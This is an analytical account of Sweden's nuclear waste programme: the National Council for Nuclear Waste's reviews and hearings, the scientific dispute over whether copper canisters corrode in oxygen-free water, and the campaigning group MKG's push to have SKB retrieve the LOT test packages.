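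According to Milkas (2025), SSM concluded in its review of SKB's 2022 RD&D programme that SKB had in all essential respects taken account of SSM's and the Council's comments on the previous programme. Milkas opposes the project and has no reason to make SKB look good, so this account of SSM's verdict is credible. But it does not show what SKB changed in its work on the insert, or whether SKB would have done the same without the Council.

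The government's answer was reasonable as long as the review process worked. The law requires SKB to submit a programme every three years, whatever the licence says. But how well that safeguard works depends on who reviews the programme. The government was relying on the Council as one of the reviewers, and the Council's mandate ended eleven months after the licence decision.

The government responded similarly to other Council proposals. The Council wanted a long pilot phase in which SKB would place canisters in at least two tunnels, to check that digging, depositing and sealing did not interfere with one another. The government required a safety report at each step but preferred not to regulate the steps further. The Council asked for conditions on preserving information, but the government left this to the RD&D programme. The Council also proposed that authorities, municipalities, environmental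 organisations and SKB form a broad group to follow the project, perhaps convened by the Council. The government required SKB to meet at least once a year with the two municipalities, and with authorities and organisations the municipalities proposed, but only about local environmental matters.

### Did the Council make the engineers think differently?

Scholars who have studied the history of the Swedish waste programme, one of them a Council member, argue that the Council (KASAM) also helped to change the programme's culture. In the 1970s scientists and engineers designed the programme and treated it as a technical problem. Over the following decades SKB and the regulators came to accept that they also needed knowledge of politics, law and ethics.

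The main evidence is a series of workshops that KASAM began in 1987. The first was on ethics, radioactive waste and uncertainty, the second, in 1988, was on whether science could give definite answers about final disposal, and the third, in 1990, was on decisions under uncertainty. Each lasted two or three days and was attended by about 40 to 50 people, including university researchers invited by KASAM and the leaders of SKB and the regulators. KASAM published the papers and discussions. From 1992 it also invited local politicians and a representative of an environmental organisation opposed to nuclear power. Claes Thegerström, chief executive of SKB from 2003 to 2012, later said that he and his colleagues had valued meeting people from outside "the machinery" and that this had broadened their view.

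SKB's behaviour did change. In 1992 it wrote to all 286 Swedish municipalities to ask whether they were interested in a preliminary study, and promised not to force the repository on anyone. In 1997 it appointed a chief executive who was an economist with political experience. SKI had started its Dialogue Project in 1990. From 2004, SKB financed 18 research projects by political scientists, sociologists, lawyers, historians and others.

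KASAM's influence is hard to separate from that of the protests. Local opposition had already forced SKB to stop drilling in the mid-1980s, and voters in Storuman and Malå, the two northern municipalities that agreed to preliminary studies, rejected the repository in referendums in 1995 and 1997. SKB therefore had good reason to learn about politics even without KASAM's influence. The scholars accept that both pressures mattered. Thegerström's statement supports a modest version of their argument, that KASAM gave the engineers a place to take such questions seriously without having to defend themselves.

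A dispute over research money shows the limits of the change. In 2002 KASAM proposed a programme of social science and humanities research on nuclear waste, which would cost about SEK 10 million a year and run until SKB had all its permits. KASAM wanted a body independent of SKB to run it, possibly KASAM itself. SKB answered that the law made the industry responsible for research and that the authorities' job was to review it. The government gave KASAM no money for the programme, and SKB set up its own. Three independent university researchers assessed the applications, which gave SKB's programme some protection from the company's influence. But the programme ended in 2011, the year SKB applied for its licence, so it missed the licensing process, which might have given researchers plenty to study.

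The application SKB submitted that year again concentrated on science and engineering. In 2016 SSM inspected the company's safety leadership and found that managers did not actively ask for dissenting opinions and that employees had become silent. SKB replaced its chief executive four months later without giving an official reason. The findings matter especially for the safety case because a company that discourages its staff from raising problems depends more on outsiders to find them. They also show that two decades of workshops had not made openness routine.

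### The transparency programme

By the mid-2000s SKB was preparing its application. The Council asked the ministry, SKB, the regulators, local and regional bodies and environmental organisations what they wanted from the Council, and concluded that the process needed to be more open. In 2006 it decided on a transparency programme. According to the Council's slides, the programme was meant to prepare the Council to advise the government, improve the basis for decisions and be useful to all the parties.

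The programme consisted mainly of dialogue meetings and public hearings. At the meetings, the Council asked the parties which questions needed further examination, and it then chose some of them for the hearings. It ran the hearings using RISCOM, a method from earlier Swedish and European projects on risk communication. RISCOM separates three things a listener may want to test: whether a claim is true, whether a decision is fair and acceptable to society, and whether the speaker is sincere. Before a hearing, the Council set out the background and gathered knowledge. At the hearing, its members and staff questioned the parties closely, which RISCOM calls "stretching" them. Afterwards, the Council documented and analysed what the parties had said.

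The Council held seven hearings between March 2007 and December 2009:

- deep boreholes as an alternative to KBS-3
- the decommissioning of nuclear installations
- systems analysis of final disposal
- site selection
- participation and democracy
- copper corrosion in contact with water
- who speaks the truth about nuclear waste

The Council's outline of March 2008 did not include copper as a topic, so the Council evidently adjusted the programme as the scientific dispute grew. The last hearing in the outline, planned for the autumn of 2010, was on values, judgements and critical assumptions in the safety case.

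The Council commissioned an evaluation from the Umeå Centre for Evaluation Research at Umeå University. The evaluators interviewed ten key actors, including SKB, SSM, the ministry, MKG and Milkas. They also sent a questionnaire to people who had attended the hearings, and 121 of the roughly 360 who received it replied. Because the response rate was low and most respondents already had a strong interest in the subject, the replies are better evidence of how regular participants saw the programme than of any effect on the public.

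All the parties valued the dialogue with the Council and felt that it treated them with respect. Respondents' confidence in the Council, SSM and the two municipalities rose, while the government and the Environmental Protection Agency lost some credibility. But the hearings attracted few people who were not already involved, and people who worked with nuclear waste every day learned little new from them. Many participants thought that speakers repeated familiar arguments instead of examining them, and some found the conversations in the breaks more useful.

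KASAM had invited both the industry and the environmental organisations to its workshops since 1992, so the evaluators seem too generous in crediting the Council with creating a place where the two could meet for the first time. The public setting and the close questioning were new, however.

Orla Vigsø, a researcher who analysed the arguments at two of the hearings, observed that MKG used the same concepts and language as SKB and the authorities, and that SKB respected MKG more than Milkas for that reason. Both sides complained that Vigsø had described them too crudely. Still, the observation suggests that outsiders were taken more seriously when they argued as specialists, even on a platform meant to broaden the discussion.

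### Was it there to legitimise a decision?

In 2012 one of the evaluators reached a harsher conclusion: the programme served partly to make the government's eventual decision on the repository legitimate, and the environmental organisations, which received money and a platform but no power, had largely been co-opted. The government needed the public to accept that decision. From 2010 it also needed a credible answer to the waste problem, because parliament had voted to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. On this view, a respected council that let everyone speak would help with both.

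The argument rests partly on timing, because SKB had chosen its method long before the hearings began. It also rests on control, because only SKB had the resources to develop a solution and the government reserved the right to ignore the Council's advice. The government had also appointed the Council and met it informally, and the evaluator wrote that it used those meetings to steer the Council discreetly. That claim is hard to weigh, because the evaluators did not learn what the government and the Council discussed, and the evaluator reported no other evidence of informal steering. One person interviewed for the evaluation was convinced that new arguments had affected SKB but that the company would never admit it.

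Much of this is persuasive, and the Council would probably have agreed that it wanted a decision people could accept. But a process that serves the government's need for legitimacy can also expose faults in the project. Little more than a year before SKB applied, the Council held a public hearing on whether the copper would corrode, which seems unlikely if its only purpose was to make approval easier for SKB. The claim that the programme had failed to influence the key decisions also came early, before the Court or the government had ruled on the application.

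The charge of co-option is easier to test by looking at what the organisations did. MKG and Milkas remained critical of KBS-3 after the hearings, and the programme did not remove their doubts.

### Compared with a regulator and a campaigning organisation

At a seminar on the cost of nuclear waste, the Council's host hoped that participants would see its standing as a free-standing scientific committee as "a kind of guarantee", according to KASAM's *Kärnavfall kostnader och finansiering* (2005). They would not have to rely only on facts from the nuclear power side. The Council was independent of that side, but its independence differed from both SSM's and MKG's:

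| | The Council | SSM | MKG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the people | The government, for fixed terms | A state authority employing its own specialists | The organisation itself |
| Source of money | State budget under the 1992 terms | The state, with some costs covered by the Fund | The Fund until January 2017, then a state grant |
| Access | Meetings with the ministry and all parties | Power to inspect SKB and reject its safety reports | Consultations, public documents and the courts |
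| Duty to conclude | Had to assess SKB's work, but not to approve or reject it | Had to recommend for or against a licence and rule on each safety report | None |

The government had more control over the Council than over MKG. It picked the Council's members, set their task and decided when their work would end. MKG also depended on public money, but its member organisations would survive if the money ended, and they could take SKB to court. The Council had no such organisations to defend it. But it also did not have to satisfy supporters who had already made up their minds about nuclear power, which made it easier for SKB and the municipalities to trust its motives.

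SSM could learn things that the Council and the paid critics could not, because its inspectors could go into SKB and ask, for example, whether employees felt free to raise problems. The Council's terms of reference gave it no such right, so it worked mainly from SKB's reports, published research and what people were willing to tell it.

Another difference was that SSM eventually had to say whether SKB's evidence was good enough, knowing that some questions would remain open. The Council could recommend more research without having to weigh the consequences of waiting, so it could dwell on uncertainties that a regulator might feel pressed to resolve, as it did when it kept raising the iron insert. But a government that has to decide may find it hard to tell whether an uncertainty should stop the project or only calls for more study.

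The Council also had no laboratory, so when research groups reached opposite results about copper in water without oxygen, it could bring them together at a hearing and compare their publications, but not repeat their experiments.

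## The dispute over copper corrosion in oxygen-free water

Copper tarnishes in air because oxygen attacks it. A newly sealed repository will contain some air, trapped in the bentonite, but corrosion, microbes and minerals should use up its oxygen within about 200 years. After that, the copper canisters will stand in groundwater without dissolved oxygen. SKB's safety case held that pure, oxygen-free water hardly corrodes copper. From 1986, a small group of researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm reported experiments that suggested otherwise.

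### Why copper should be stable

A metal is thermodynamically immune if corrosion would increase the free energy of the metal and its surroundings, because such a reaction does not happen by itself. The textbook reaction between copper and pure water is:

2Cu + H₂O → Cu₂O + H₂

Copper takes oxygen from the water to form copper oxide, and the hydrogen escapes as gas. The reaction stops once enough hydrogen has collected, so the hydrogen pressure at that point measures how well copper resists water. *Corrosion of Copper by Water* (Szakálos, Hultquist and Wikmark, 2007) gives the conventional value as about 10⁻¹⁶ bar at 20°C. Hydrogen in ordinary air is at about 5 × 10⁻⁷ bar, billions of times higher. If that conventional value is right, the reaction stops almost as soon as it starts. SKB chose copper in 1978 partly for this reason, according to SSM's foreword to Becker and Hermansson's *Evolution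 of hydrogen by copper in ultrapure water without dissolved oxygen* (2011).

Groundwater also contains sulphide, which corrodes copper even without oxygen, forming copper sulphide and releasing hydrogen. The reaction is slow because sulphide has to diffuse through the compacted bentonite to reach the canister. *Critical review of the literature on the corrosion of copper by water* (King 2010), a report SKB commissioned from a consultant, repeated SKB's estimate that corrosion would remove less than 5 millimetres of copper in 100,000 years, with sulphide responsible for more than 95 per cent of the loss. The KTH group accepted that oxygen and sulphide corrode copper but claimed that water does too.

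### Hydrogen in a flask

In *Hydrogen evolution in corrosion of copper in pure water* (1986), Gunnar Hultquist reported placing polished copper foil with a total surface of 1,460 square centimetres in a flask holding 1.2 litres of distilled water at about 24°C. He left the air in the flask and measured hydrogen above the water with an electrochemical probe. The hydrogen began to rise clearly after about 650 hours and kept rising until the experiment ended at about 1,200 hours. He thought that hydrogen had been forming from the start but had combined with the trapped oxygen until the oxygen ran out. Both the hydrogen and the copper's weight gain implied a corrosion rate of about 0.9 micrometres a year.

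The flask was a poor test of oxygen-free water, although the two measurements agreed impressively well. King calculated that the oxygen in it at the start could account for 127 of the 169 milligrams of copper that had reacted, and air leaking past the seal for the rest. Two other groups soon looked for the hydrogen and did not find it. In 1987 Simpson and Schenk, funded by the Swiss waste organisation Nagra, could have detected a corrosion rate of 0.003 micrometres a year. Hultquist objected that they had used salty water and might have used copper with a different surface. Eriksen (1989), funded by SKB, tested similar copper in distilled water for 61 days, also found no hydrogen, and suggested that Hultquist's probe had drifted. Szakálos and colleagues later accepted that humidity had disturbed the probe and that its readings were questionable. The case for corrosion by water therefore depends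 on the later experiments.

Hultquist had meanwhile tried a simpler comparison. He sealed copper and water in glass tubes, some with a palladium membrane, which lets hydrogen through, and some with platinum, which holds it back. If hydrogen stops the corrosion, the copper should keep corroding only under palladium. He and his colleagues reported that after 3,000 hours the layer of corrosion was five to six times thicker under palladium. King replied that a leaking palladium seal would have the same effect. Möller repeated the comparison for two years and reported no difference, in a 1995 publication by the Swedish inspectorate SKI. But the KTH group kept some of its own tubes for 15 years, and *Detection of hydrogen in corrosion of copper in pure water* (Hultquist, Szakálos and colleagues, 2008) reported that water had continued to corrode the copper.

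### The palladium experiment of 2007

Szakálos and colleagues built an apparatus that did not use the old probe. A steel vessel held a glass beaker containing copper foil and 90 millilitres of deionised water. A palladium membrane 0.1 millimetres thick separated the vessel from an evacuated chamber above it. Only hydrogen could pass through the membrane, so a rise in pressure in the upper chamber meant that hydrogen had formed below.

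Pumping had removed most of the air, and the copper consumed nearly all the remaining oxygen in about 1,280 hours. The first clear sign of hydrogen came at 1,350 hours, when the vessel was at 62°C. At 73°C the hydrogen pressure levelled off at about 1 millibar, some 2,000 times its level in air. A run without copper, at 63°C and 73°C, produced no detectable hydrogen.

This test gave much stronger evidence than the flask had. King objected that nobody had identified the gas as hydrogen, but the article reports an independent analysis that did. The run without copper was a sensible control, though it lasted 726 hours in total, while the main run lasted more than 2,300. The larger weakness was the lack of an identified corrosion product that could explain the hydrogen. X-ray analysis found ordinary copper oxides, which cannot account for a hydrogen pressure of 1 millibar if the textbook values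 are right. The group instead proposed an unknown compound of copper, oxygen and hydrogen, but without knowing exactly what it was, nobody could calculate whether it could form.

Szakálos and colleagues concluded that water would keep corroding copper wherever hydrogen could escape. In *Water Corrodes Copper*, Hultquist, Szakálos and colleagues (2009) wrote that a canister might need more than a metre of copper to last 100,000 years. SKB planned to use five centimetres.

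### The seminar of 2009

SSM had already commissioned a review of the group's methods, *A Review of Evidence for Corrosion of Copper by water* (2009). On 16 November 2009 the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste brought the two sides together in Stockholm before almost 300 people. SKB, KTH, SSM and the Council chose four foreign specialists as a panel, according to the Council's report, *Mechanisms of Copper Corrosion in Aqueous Environments* (2009). This was a fair way to hold a debate, but the panel was not neutral, because one member, Gaik Khuan Chuah, was a co-author of *Water Corrodes Copper*.

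Peter Szakálos argued that engineers already knew the effect from practice. He said the copper cooling systems of power generators and particle accelerators corrode by about a micrometre a year in purified, degassed water. The Council's experts later replied that small amounts of oxygen, between 50 and 2,000 parts per billion, can corrode copper faster than lower or higher concentrations. Corrosion in a cooling system is therefore weak evidence that copper corrodes without oxygen, unless someone has measured the oxygen closely.

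The two sides also disagreed about the theory. SKB's computer calculations indicated that solid copper hydroxide, a candidate for the missing compound, would break down into copper oxide and water. The KTH group had calculated that a hydroxyl group, one oxygen atom joined to one hydrogen atom, would bind strongly to copper, and took this as support for a stable hydroxide. But its model contained only one hydroxyl group on a copper surface, so the result is stronger evidence that copper attracts hydroxyl than that a layer of hydroxide can keep growing.

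In November 2010, two of the four panel members met two representatives of the Council and Fraser King at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Nobody from KTH attended, and King had already begun his review for SKB. The Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste's *Minutes of the discussion workshop on Mechanisms of Copper Corrosion* (2010) are therefore a better record of the majority view than of the whole dispute. They include a helpful argument by Digby Macdonald of Pennsylvania State University, who had sat on the panel.

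Macdonald pointed out that copper is not simply immune or vulnerable, because the result depends on what the water already contains. When copper corrodes, copper ions enter the water and hydrogen forms. He multiplied the two together:

P = √(hydrogen pressure) × concentration of copper ions

Strictly, both are effective values, corrected for how the substances behave in a mixture. At a given acidity and temperature, copper corrodes as long as P is below a fixed limit. In perfectly pure water P starts at zero, so some copper must dissolve. As it does, P rises until it reaches the limit and the corrosion stops. Sulphide raises the limit greatly, so copper can keep corroding in groundwater that contains it.

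Two laboratories could thus start with slightly different water and get opposite results without either result violating thermodynamics. But Macdonald's argument does not fully explain the KTH results. According to the minutes, pure water can corrode copper at 25°C only when the hydrogen pressure is below about 10⁻¹¹ atmospheres. The KTH group measured pressures tens of millions of times higher. A trace of sulphide or some other impurity might explain the difference, but nobody had shown that one was present.

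The experts concluded that the proposed reaction would not shorten the life of the canisters. They also asked an independent laboratory to repeat the experiment as exactly as possible.

### Studsvik finds hydrogen

SSM and a Finnish research programme paid for a repetition at the company Studsvik. Becker and Hermansson used the same two-chamber design, with 140 square centimetres of copper foil in 90 millilitres of water at 60°C. They ran copper twice and then platinum once, for about three weeks each time. Before they first emptied the upper chamber, after about two weeks, the pressures were:

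| Foil in the water | Pressure in the upper chamber (millibar) |
|---|---|
| Copper, first run | 0.072 |
| Copper, second run | 0.054 |
| Platinum | 0.002 |

The platinum reading was no higher than leakage alone would have produced. In December 2010 King wrote that no other researchers had been able to reproduce the KTH observations, but less than a year later this was no longer true. SSM wrote in its foreword that corrosion was the most obvious explanation, but that the experiment did not allow firm conclusions about canisters in a repository.

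The experiment had its own weaknesses. The water contained unexpected metals afterwards, including copper after the platinum run, probably because the glass had absorbed copper earlier and then released it. The gas samples were mostly nitrogen and oxygen, though they held far more hydrogen than air does. The order of the runs was also a problem. If the steel had contained hydrogen and slowly released it, each run would have produced less hydrogen than the one before, which is the pattern in the table. The drop from the second copper run to the platinum run looks too steep for this to explain fully, but another copper run after the platinum would have settled the question.

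### SKB finds hydrogen without copper

SKB paid for its own repetition of the experiment, in which researchers monitored the pressure in three set-ups, two of them reference systems. They too found hydrogen. But SKB reported in 2014 that the pressure at first rose in much the same way with or without copper in the water, and that the steel parts were probably one source of the gas. SKB's follow-up, *Copper in ultrapure water* (2015), again used a glass beaker inside a stainless steel vessel with a palladium membrane in the lid.

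This was a serious challenge because the KTH group had mostly used steel vessels. It did not rule out that copper produced some hydrogen, and SKB's report left that possibility open. It also contradicted the 2007 run without copper, in which Szakálos and colleagues had found no hydrogen from a steel vessel at temperatures similar to those of their copper run.

Hultquist, Graham and colleagues (2015) responded to the suspicion that the steel container had affected their earlier measurements by putting copper and water in a glass tube inside a titanium vessel (*Corrosion of copper in distilled water without O2*). At about 50°C, the pressure again levelled off in the millibar range, close to the value they had measured in steel. They took this as proof that the container did not affect the result.

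The group's 2015 test in a titanium vessel was less decisive than they thought, because titanium can contain hydrogen too. Hultquist, Graham and colleagues had noted in *Hydrogen gas production during corrosion of copper by water* (2011) that commercial titanium normally contains about 20 parts per million of hydrogen by weight. At that level, three grams of titanium contain as much hydrogen as the group's copper had released as gas during 18,800 hours in a steel vessel. Titanium does not release its hydrogen easily, and the group had needed heat and a vacuum to remove it from another piece of equipment. Still, the 2015 article does not report testing the titanium vessel without copper, which would have been the obvious control.

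The KTH side's best evidence is how the hydrogen pressure behaved over long periods. In a 13,800-hour experiment, it levelled off at 0.4 millibars at 21°C and 1.4 millibars at 55°C. When the researchers cooled the vessel, the pressure slowly fell, as one would expect if hydrogen was turning the corrosion product back into copper and water. A steel vessel that merely leaked hydrogen would not obviously show this fall, although the palladium and the copper also absorb and release hydrogen as the temperature changes.

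Johansson, Lilja and Brinck (2011) offered what may be a middle explanation in *On the formation of hydrogen gas on copper in anoxic water*. They argued that copper cannot corrode in bulk into any of its known compounds, but that reactions on its surface could explain the gas. If they are right, the hydrogen is real, but the reaction should end once it has used up the available surface. Christina Lilja had presented SKB's case at the Council's seminar.

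### What the rates would mean for a canister

The 5-centimetre copper shell is 50,000 micrometres thick. Spread evenly over 100,000 years, that allows a loss of 0.5 micrometres a year before nothing is left. The published rates compare with this limit as follows:

| Basis of the rate | Micrometres a year | Even loss in 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for a 5 cm shell | 0.5 | 50 mm |
| SKB's estimate, mainly sulphide | less than 0.05 | less than 5 mm |
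| Becker and Hermansson, 60°C | 0.0017–0.0026 | 0.17–0.26 mm |
| Hultquist and colleagues (2015), room temperature | 0.01–0.1 | 1–10 mm |
| Hultquist (1986), about 24°C | about 0.9 | about 90 mm |
| Hultquist and colleagues (2011), 52°C | about 1 | about 100 mm |
| Hultquist and colleagues (2009), extrapolation | at least 10 | at least 1 m |

The Studsvik rate is a rough estimate, and Becker and Hermansson warned against applying it to a repository. It rests on several assumptions, including that all the hydrogen passed through the membrane. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, the copper would lose less than 3 millimetres. The KTH group's own 2015 estimate also implies that most of the shell would remain intact.

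The corrosion rate of about 1 micrometre a year reported in 2011 would eventually make a canister fail if it lasted, but it seems too high. The KTH group based it on 5 × 10⁻⁸ moles of hydrogen a day from 140 square centimetres of copper. Becker and Hermansson used the same area of copper, and their conversion method would give about 0.02 micrometres a year for that amount of hydrogen. The KTH group also assumed that half the hydrogen had gone into the metal, but that would only double the rate to about 0.04 micrometres a year.

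The prediction of a metre is weaker still. It comes from a line drawn through results for a gold alloy after 20 hours, copper after seven weeks and 15 years, and coins from the warship Vasa, which lay in mud and water for 333 years. These results measure different things, from copper released into water to the depth at which the researchers found oxygen in the metal. The prediction also assumes that corrosion speeds up with time, but SKB reported that corrosion slowed in its short-term experiments. The Council's experts objected that many of the rates the group used were measured in water containing oxygen. To lose a metre in 100,000 years, copper would have to corrode 100 to 1,000 times faster than the group estimated in 2015.

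### Pits, cracks and brittle metal

All these figures assume that the copper thins at the same rate everywhere. Uniform loss is easy to allow for, because engineers can measure an average rate, multiply it by time and add a margin. But a canister fails when corrosion makes a single hole through it, which can happen while the average loss is still very small.

In pitting, corrosion concentrates on small spots. If a canister lost 5 millimetres of copper on average, the upper end of SKB's estimate, a pit ten times as deep would go through the full 5 centimetres of copper. The Council's experts described how pits might start in the early years, while oxygen is still present. The bentonite will not absorb water evenly, so one part of the canister could be wet while another is dry, and salt could collect on the warm metal. Such differences can make one spot dissolve while the surrounding surface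 drives the reaction.

Stress corrosion cracking occurs when a susceptible material is under tension in a suitable chemical environment. A crack can cut through the copper while removing very little of it, so weighing the metal before and after a test would not reveal the damage. Welds and areas deformed during manufacturing deserve particular attention, and the experts asked for their effects to be established.

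Hydrogen embrittlement is a different process, in which hydrogen enters the metal and makes it more likely to break under load. The KTH group argued that some of the hydrogen from corrosion did enter the copper, so the gas pressure would understate both the corrosion and the possible damage. The Council's experts saw no evidence of serious embrittlement, but they wanted a systematic study of the type of copper SKB planned to use. Sulphide also produces hydrogen as it corrodes copper, so the question is relevant even if pure water is harmless. SSM continued to publish work on this, including *Sulphide-induced stress corrosion cracking and hydrogen absorption in copper* (Becker, Forsström and colleagues, 2020), which examined both problems in oxygen-free water at 90°C containing sulphide and chloride.

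The most alarming forecasts, such as the fear of leaks after 100 years that taz reported, also make sense only if the damage is local, from pits, cracks or brittle copper. Uniform corrosion would have to remove 500 micrometres a year to get through the shell in that time, far faster than any rate in the table. Experiments that measure hydrogen from a thin foil provide little evidence about local damage.

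### Who paid, and who kept the question alive

The programme that paid environmental organisations did not produce the KTH findings. Hultquist published the first of them 19 years before the programme began, with a grant from the Swedish Natural Science Research Council. Szakálos's own company helped pay the publication costs of the 2007 article, and *Water Corrodes Copper* states that the work was done without any grant. SSM paid for part of the work published in 2011 and supported the 2015 study. None of these articles acknowledges money from MKG.

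MKG had no laboratory, but it added the researchers' articles to its online archive and publicised the Council's seminar on a page called *Scientific workshop on mechanisms of copper corrosion in aqueous environments*. Most importantly, it could raise the results in consultations and later in court, at a time when the researchers had no formal part in the licensing process. MKG deserves credit for helping to keep the issue before the decision-makers, but credit for the discovery, if it is one, belongs to the researchers.

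SSM, the regulator, commissioned a review, funded a repeat experiment that partly supported SKB's critics, and gave money to the critics themselves. The Council provided a public forum for the dispute and pressed for an independent test. With its licence application approaching, SKB would have found it hard to dismiss the matter as a few chemists' private theory.

### How SKB responded

At the seminar SKB maintained that there was no convincing evidence of corrosion by water. It still promised to include the effect in its safety assessment, though it did not expect the effect to limit the life of the canisters. This was sensible, because an analyst can calculate the damage the reaction would cause before chemists agree on whether it occurs.

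SKB also expanded its research, or at least reorganised it around the dispute. By late 2010 its programme included copper in oxygen-free water, an independent repetition of the KTH experiments, copper in compacted bentonite, and cracking in water with sulphide. Some tests took place in the rock at Äspö. In one, MiniCan, SKB placed small model canisters there for at least five years, mainly to learn how the iron insert would corrode if the copper leaked. But MiniCan ran at about 15°C, so it could not show how a canister warmed by fresh waste would behave. The Council's experts thought the programme ambitious but scattered, and asked SKB for a master plan that set out which questions it had to answer and which experiments would be critical.

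Some of the work would have been done anyway, since SKB had studied sulphide for years. But the controversy probably prompted the attempts to reproduce the KTH results and the search for a stable copper hydroxide.

SKB and the KTH group still disagreed about how the clay would affect corrosion. Both accepted that corrosion by water, if it occurs, depends on how quickly hydrogen leaves the metal. Szakálos and colleagues reasoned that most materials let hydrogen through more easily than oxygen, so a canister's surroundings could keep removing the gas and the copper would keep corroding. King expected the compacted bentonite to hold back hydrogen and dissolved copper so well that the reaction would soon stop. Tests in a steel vessel with a palladium membrane, designed to let hydrogen out, cannot show which view is right. Copper that has spent years in warm, wet bentonite provides a more relevant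 test, and SKB already had some buried at Äspö in the LOT trial packages.

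## Two demands by MKG: retrieving test packages and examining deep boreholes

MKG wanted SKB to dig up the LOT packages and publish the results before the government decided on the repository. It also wanted a proper investigation of an alternative, disposal in boreholes several kilometres deep. SKB retrieved two of the packages in 2019 and published the copper results 16 months before the licence decision. It compared boreholes with KBS-3 on paper and kept KBS-3.

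### The LOT packages

LOT stands for "long term test of buffer material", and the buffer is bentonite clay. SKB mainly wanted to know whether heat and salt would change the clay. Each package was a copper tube, four metres long and ten centimetres wide, surrounded by rings of compacted bentonite in a hole 450 metres underground. An electric heater in the lower half of the tube simulated the heat of spent fuel. Packages labelled S, for "standard", reached about 90°C, roughly the temperature SKB expects in the repository. Those labelled A, for "adverse", ran at 120°C or more to speed up the chemical reactions.

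The clay in the packages also held small copper plates called coupons. SKB had weighed them precisely, so it could weigh them again and calculate how much metal they had lost. It could not do this with the tubes, which were also made of a different grade of copper from the canisters. In 2009 SKB wrote on its website that the tubes therefore allowed no conclusions about corrosion. MKG answered that the tubes were nearly pure copper, and that their hottest part was the most important surface to examine.

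The dates below come from MKG's letter to the regulator in October 2019 and from SSM's later review:

| Package | Planned length | In the rock | SKB's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 and A1 | 1 year | Autumn 1996 to early 1998 | December 2000 |
| A0, a replacement for A1 | 1 year | Autumn 1999 to November 2001 | February 2011 |
| A2 | 5 years | Autumn 1999 to January 2006 | November 2009 |
| S2 | 5 years | Autumn 1999 to September 2019 | September 2020 (copper) |
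| A3 | 10 years | Autumn 1999 to September 2019 | September 2020 (copper) |
| S3 | 10 years | From autumn 1999, with retrieval planned for 2023 | |

### Why MKG wanted them up

Package A2 had made MKG suspicious. From the copper that had moved into the clay, SKB estimated that the hot part of the tube had lost about 9 micrometres in six years. It attributed this to oxygen trapped in the package at the start. MKG replied that bacteria and chemical reactions would have used up the oxygen within months, before much of it could reach the copper. MKG thought water had probably caused much of the corrosion.

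A longer test could help to decide between these explanations. If trapped oxygen caused the corrosion, copper left in the rock for 20 years should have corroded about as much as copper left there for six, because the oxygen runs out. If water caused it and the corrosion continued at the same rate, the loss should be more than three times as large. MKG (2020) stressed that it wanted to find out whether SKB's theory of copper corrosion was wrong, not to extrapolate a 20-year result into the long term.

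MKG also did not trust SKB to report an unwelcome result, and asked for independent research groups to be present when the packages were retrieved. It had some reason for caution. SSM's *Quality assurance review of SKB's copper corrosion experiments* (2010) covered LOT and MiniCan, and the reviewers collected MKG's views before they began. They found that SKB had departed from normal scientific practice by leaving some MiniCan measurements out of a report because it considered them obviously faulty. SSM saw no attempt to hide the measurements, since the reviewers had learned of them at a meeting with SKB.

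### MKG's letters and SKB's timetable

On 16 October 2019, at an SSM meeting on SKB's new RD&D programme, MKG asked when S2 would be retrieved. SKB answered that it already had been. Eight days later, in *Frågor om kvalitetssäkring och redovisning av resultat från LOT-försöket* (2019), MKG wrote to SSM that SKB had done the work without outside scrutiny. MKG asked SSM to obtain photographs and independent studies of the hottest copper before the government made its decision.

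In 2009 SKB named S2 as the next package to retrieve and expected to set the date in the spring of 2010. No retrieval followed, and from 2011 MKG and its members called for one. MKG suspected that SKB was putting it off because A2 had shown so much corrosion. In a draft report, Galson Sciences (2021), a consultancy hired by SSM, instead attributed the wait to SKB having extended the test from five years to 20, in line with the delays in licensing. SKB's internal papers from 1999 already mentioned 20 years as a possibility, and its 2016 RD&D programme gave 2019 as the year of retrieval.

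Still, SKB noted in its project charter, an internal document setting out the purpose of the retrieval, that critics of the repository, particularly MKG and the KTH researchers, had asked for it. This is good evidence that the pressure had some influence, but it does not show that SKB chose 2019 because of it. SKB retrieved S2 eight years after MKG had started asking, in a year it had announced three years earlier.

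The evidence that MKG influenced publication is stronger. According to MKG, SKB had told the government in April 2019 that the results would come during SSM's stepwise review, after the licence decision. Yet SKB published the copper results within about a year of the retrieval, compared with almost four years for A2 and more than nine for A0. It also gave the copper priority over the clay, which was the main subject of the test. By March 2021 it had not finished reporting the clay results.

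SKB apparently changed its plan, most likely because copper had become critical to the licence. The Land and Environment Court had asked for more evidence on the canister in January 2018, and SSM promised MKG in November 2019 that it would review the LOT work. MKG therefore shares the credit, but the letters do not show how much it deserves.

### What SKB found after twenty years

SKB's estimates of how much copper the tubes had lost, in micrometres, were:

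| Package | Years in the rock | Hot part of the tube | Cold part of the tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 6 | 2.2–9.6 | 0.6 |
| S2 | 20 | 4–5 | 0.2–0.5 |
| A3 | 20 | 9–14 | 0.2–0.5 |

The coupons had lost only 0.6 to 1.3 micrometres in 20 years, while coupons from the earlier packages had lost 1.5 to 4.8 micrometres in one to six years. Copper does not grow back, so the difference must come from local conditions. The figures are also hard to reconcile with steady corrosion. SKB concluded that most of the damage had happened early, while oxygen was available.

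SKB attributed the heavier corrosion of the hot tube to an air-filled gap beside it, which stayed open until the clay swelled. The hot copper used up oxygen faster than the cold copper, so more oxygen drifted down the gap towards it. The coupons sat inside compacted clay from the beginning and had little air near them.

SKB also calculated whether there had been enough oxygen to cause the corrosion. The air spaces in a package held about 0.7 moles of oxygen, enough to corrode all the copper surfaces to an average depth of 13 micrometres. The actual average across the hot and cold parts of the tube was 1.5 micrometres in S2 and 5 in A3. Oxygen could therefore have caused all of the corrosion, even if much of it had gone elsewhere. But the calculation does not show how much oxygen actually reached the copper, which was the point in dispute.

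### How SSM checked the work

SSM had less power over SKB than MKG had hoped. In *Svar på MKG:s frågor om kvalitetssäkring och redovisning av resultat från LOT-försöket* (2019), SSM explained that its far-reaching right to demand information applied to licence holders. SKB did not yet have a licence for the repository, so SSM could not order it to hand over test material. In *Svar till MKG* (2020), SSM added that it saw no reasonable grounds or practical means for having experts independent of SKB analyse the packages. SKB was responsible for the quality of its experiments, and SSM would examine how SKB had handled them.

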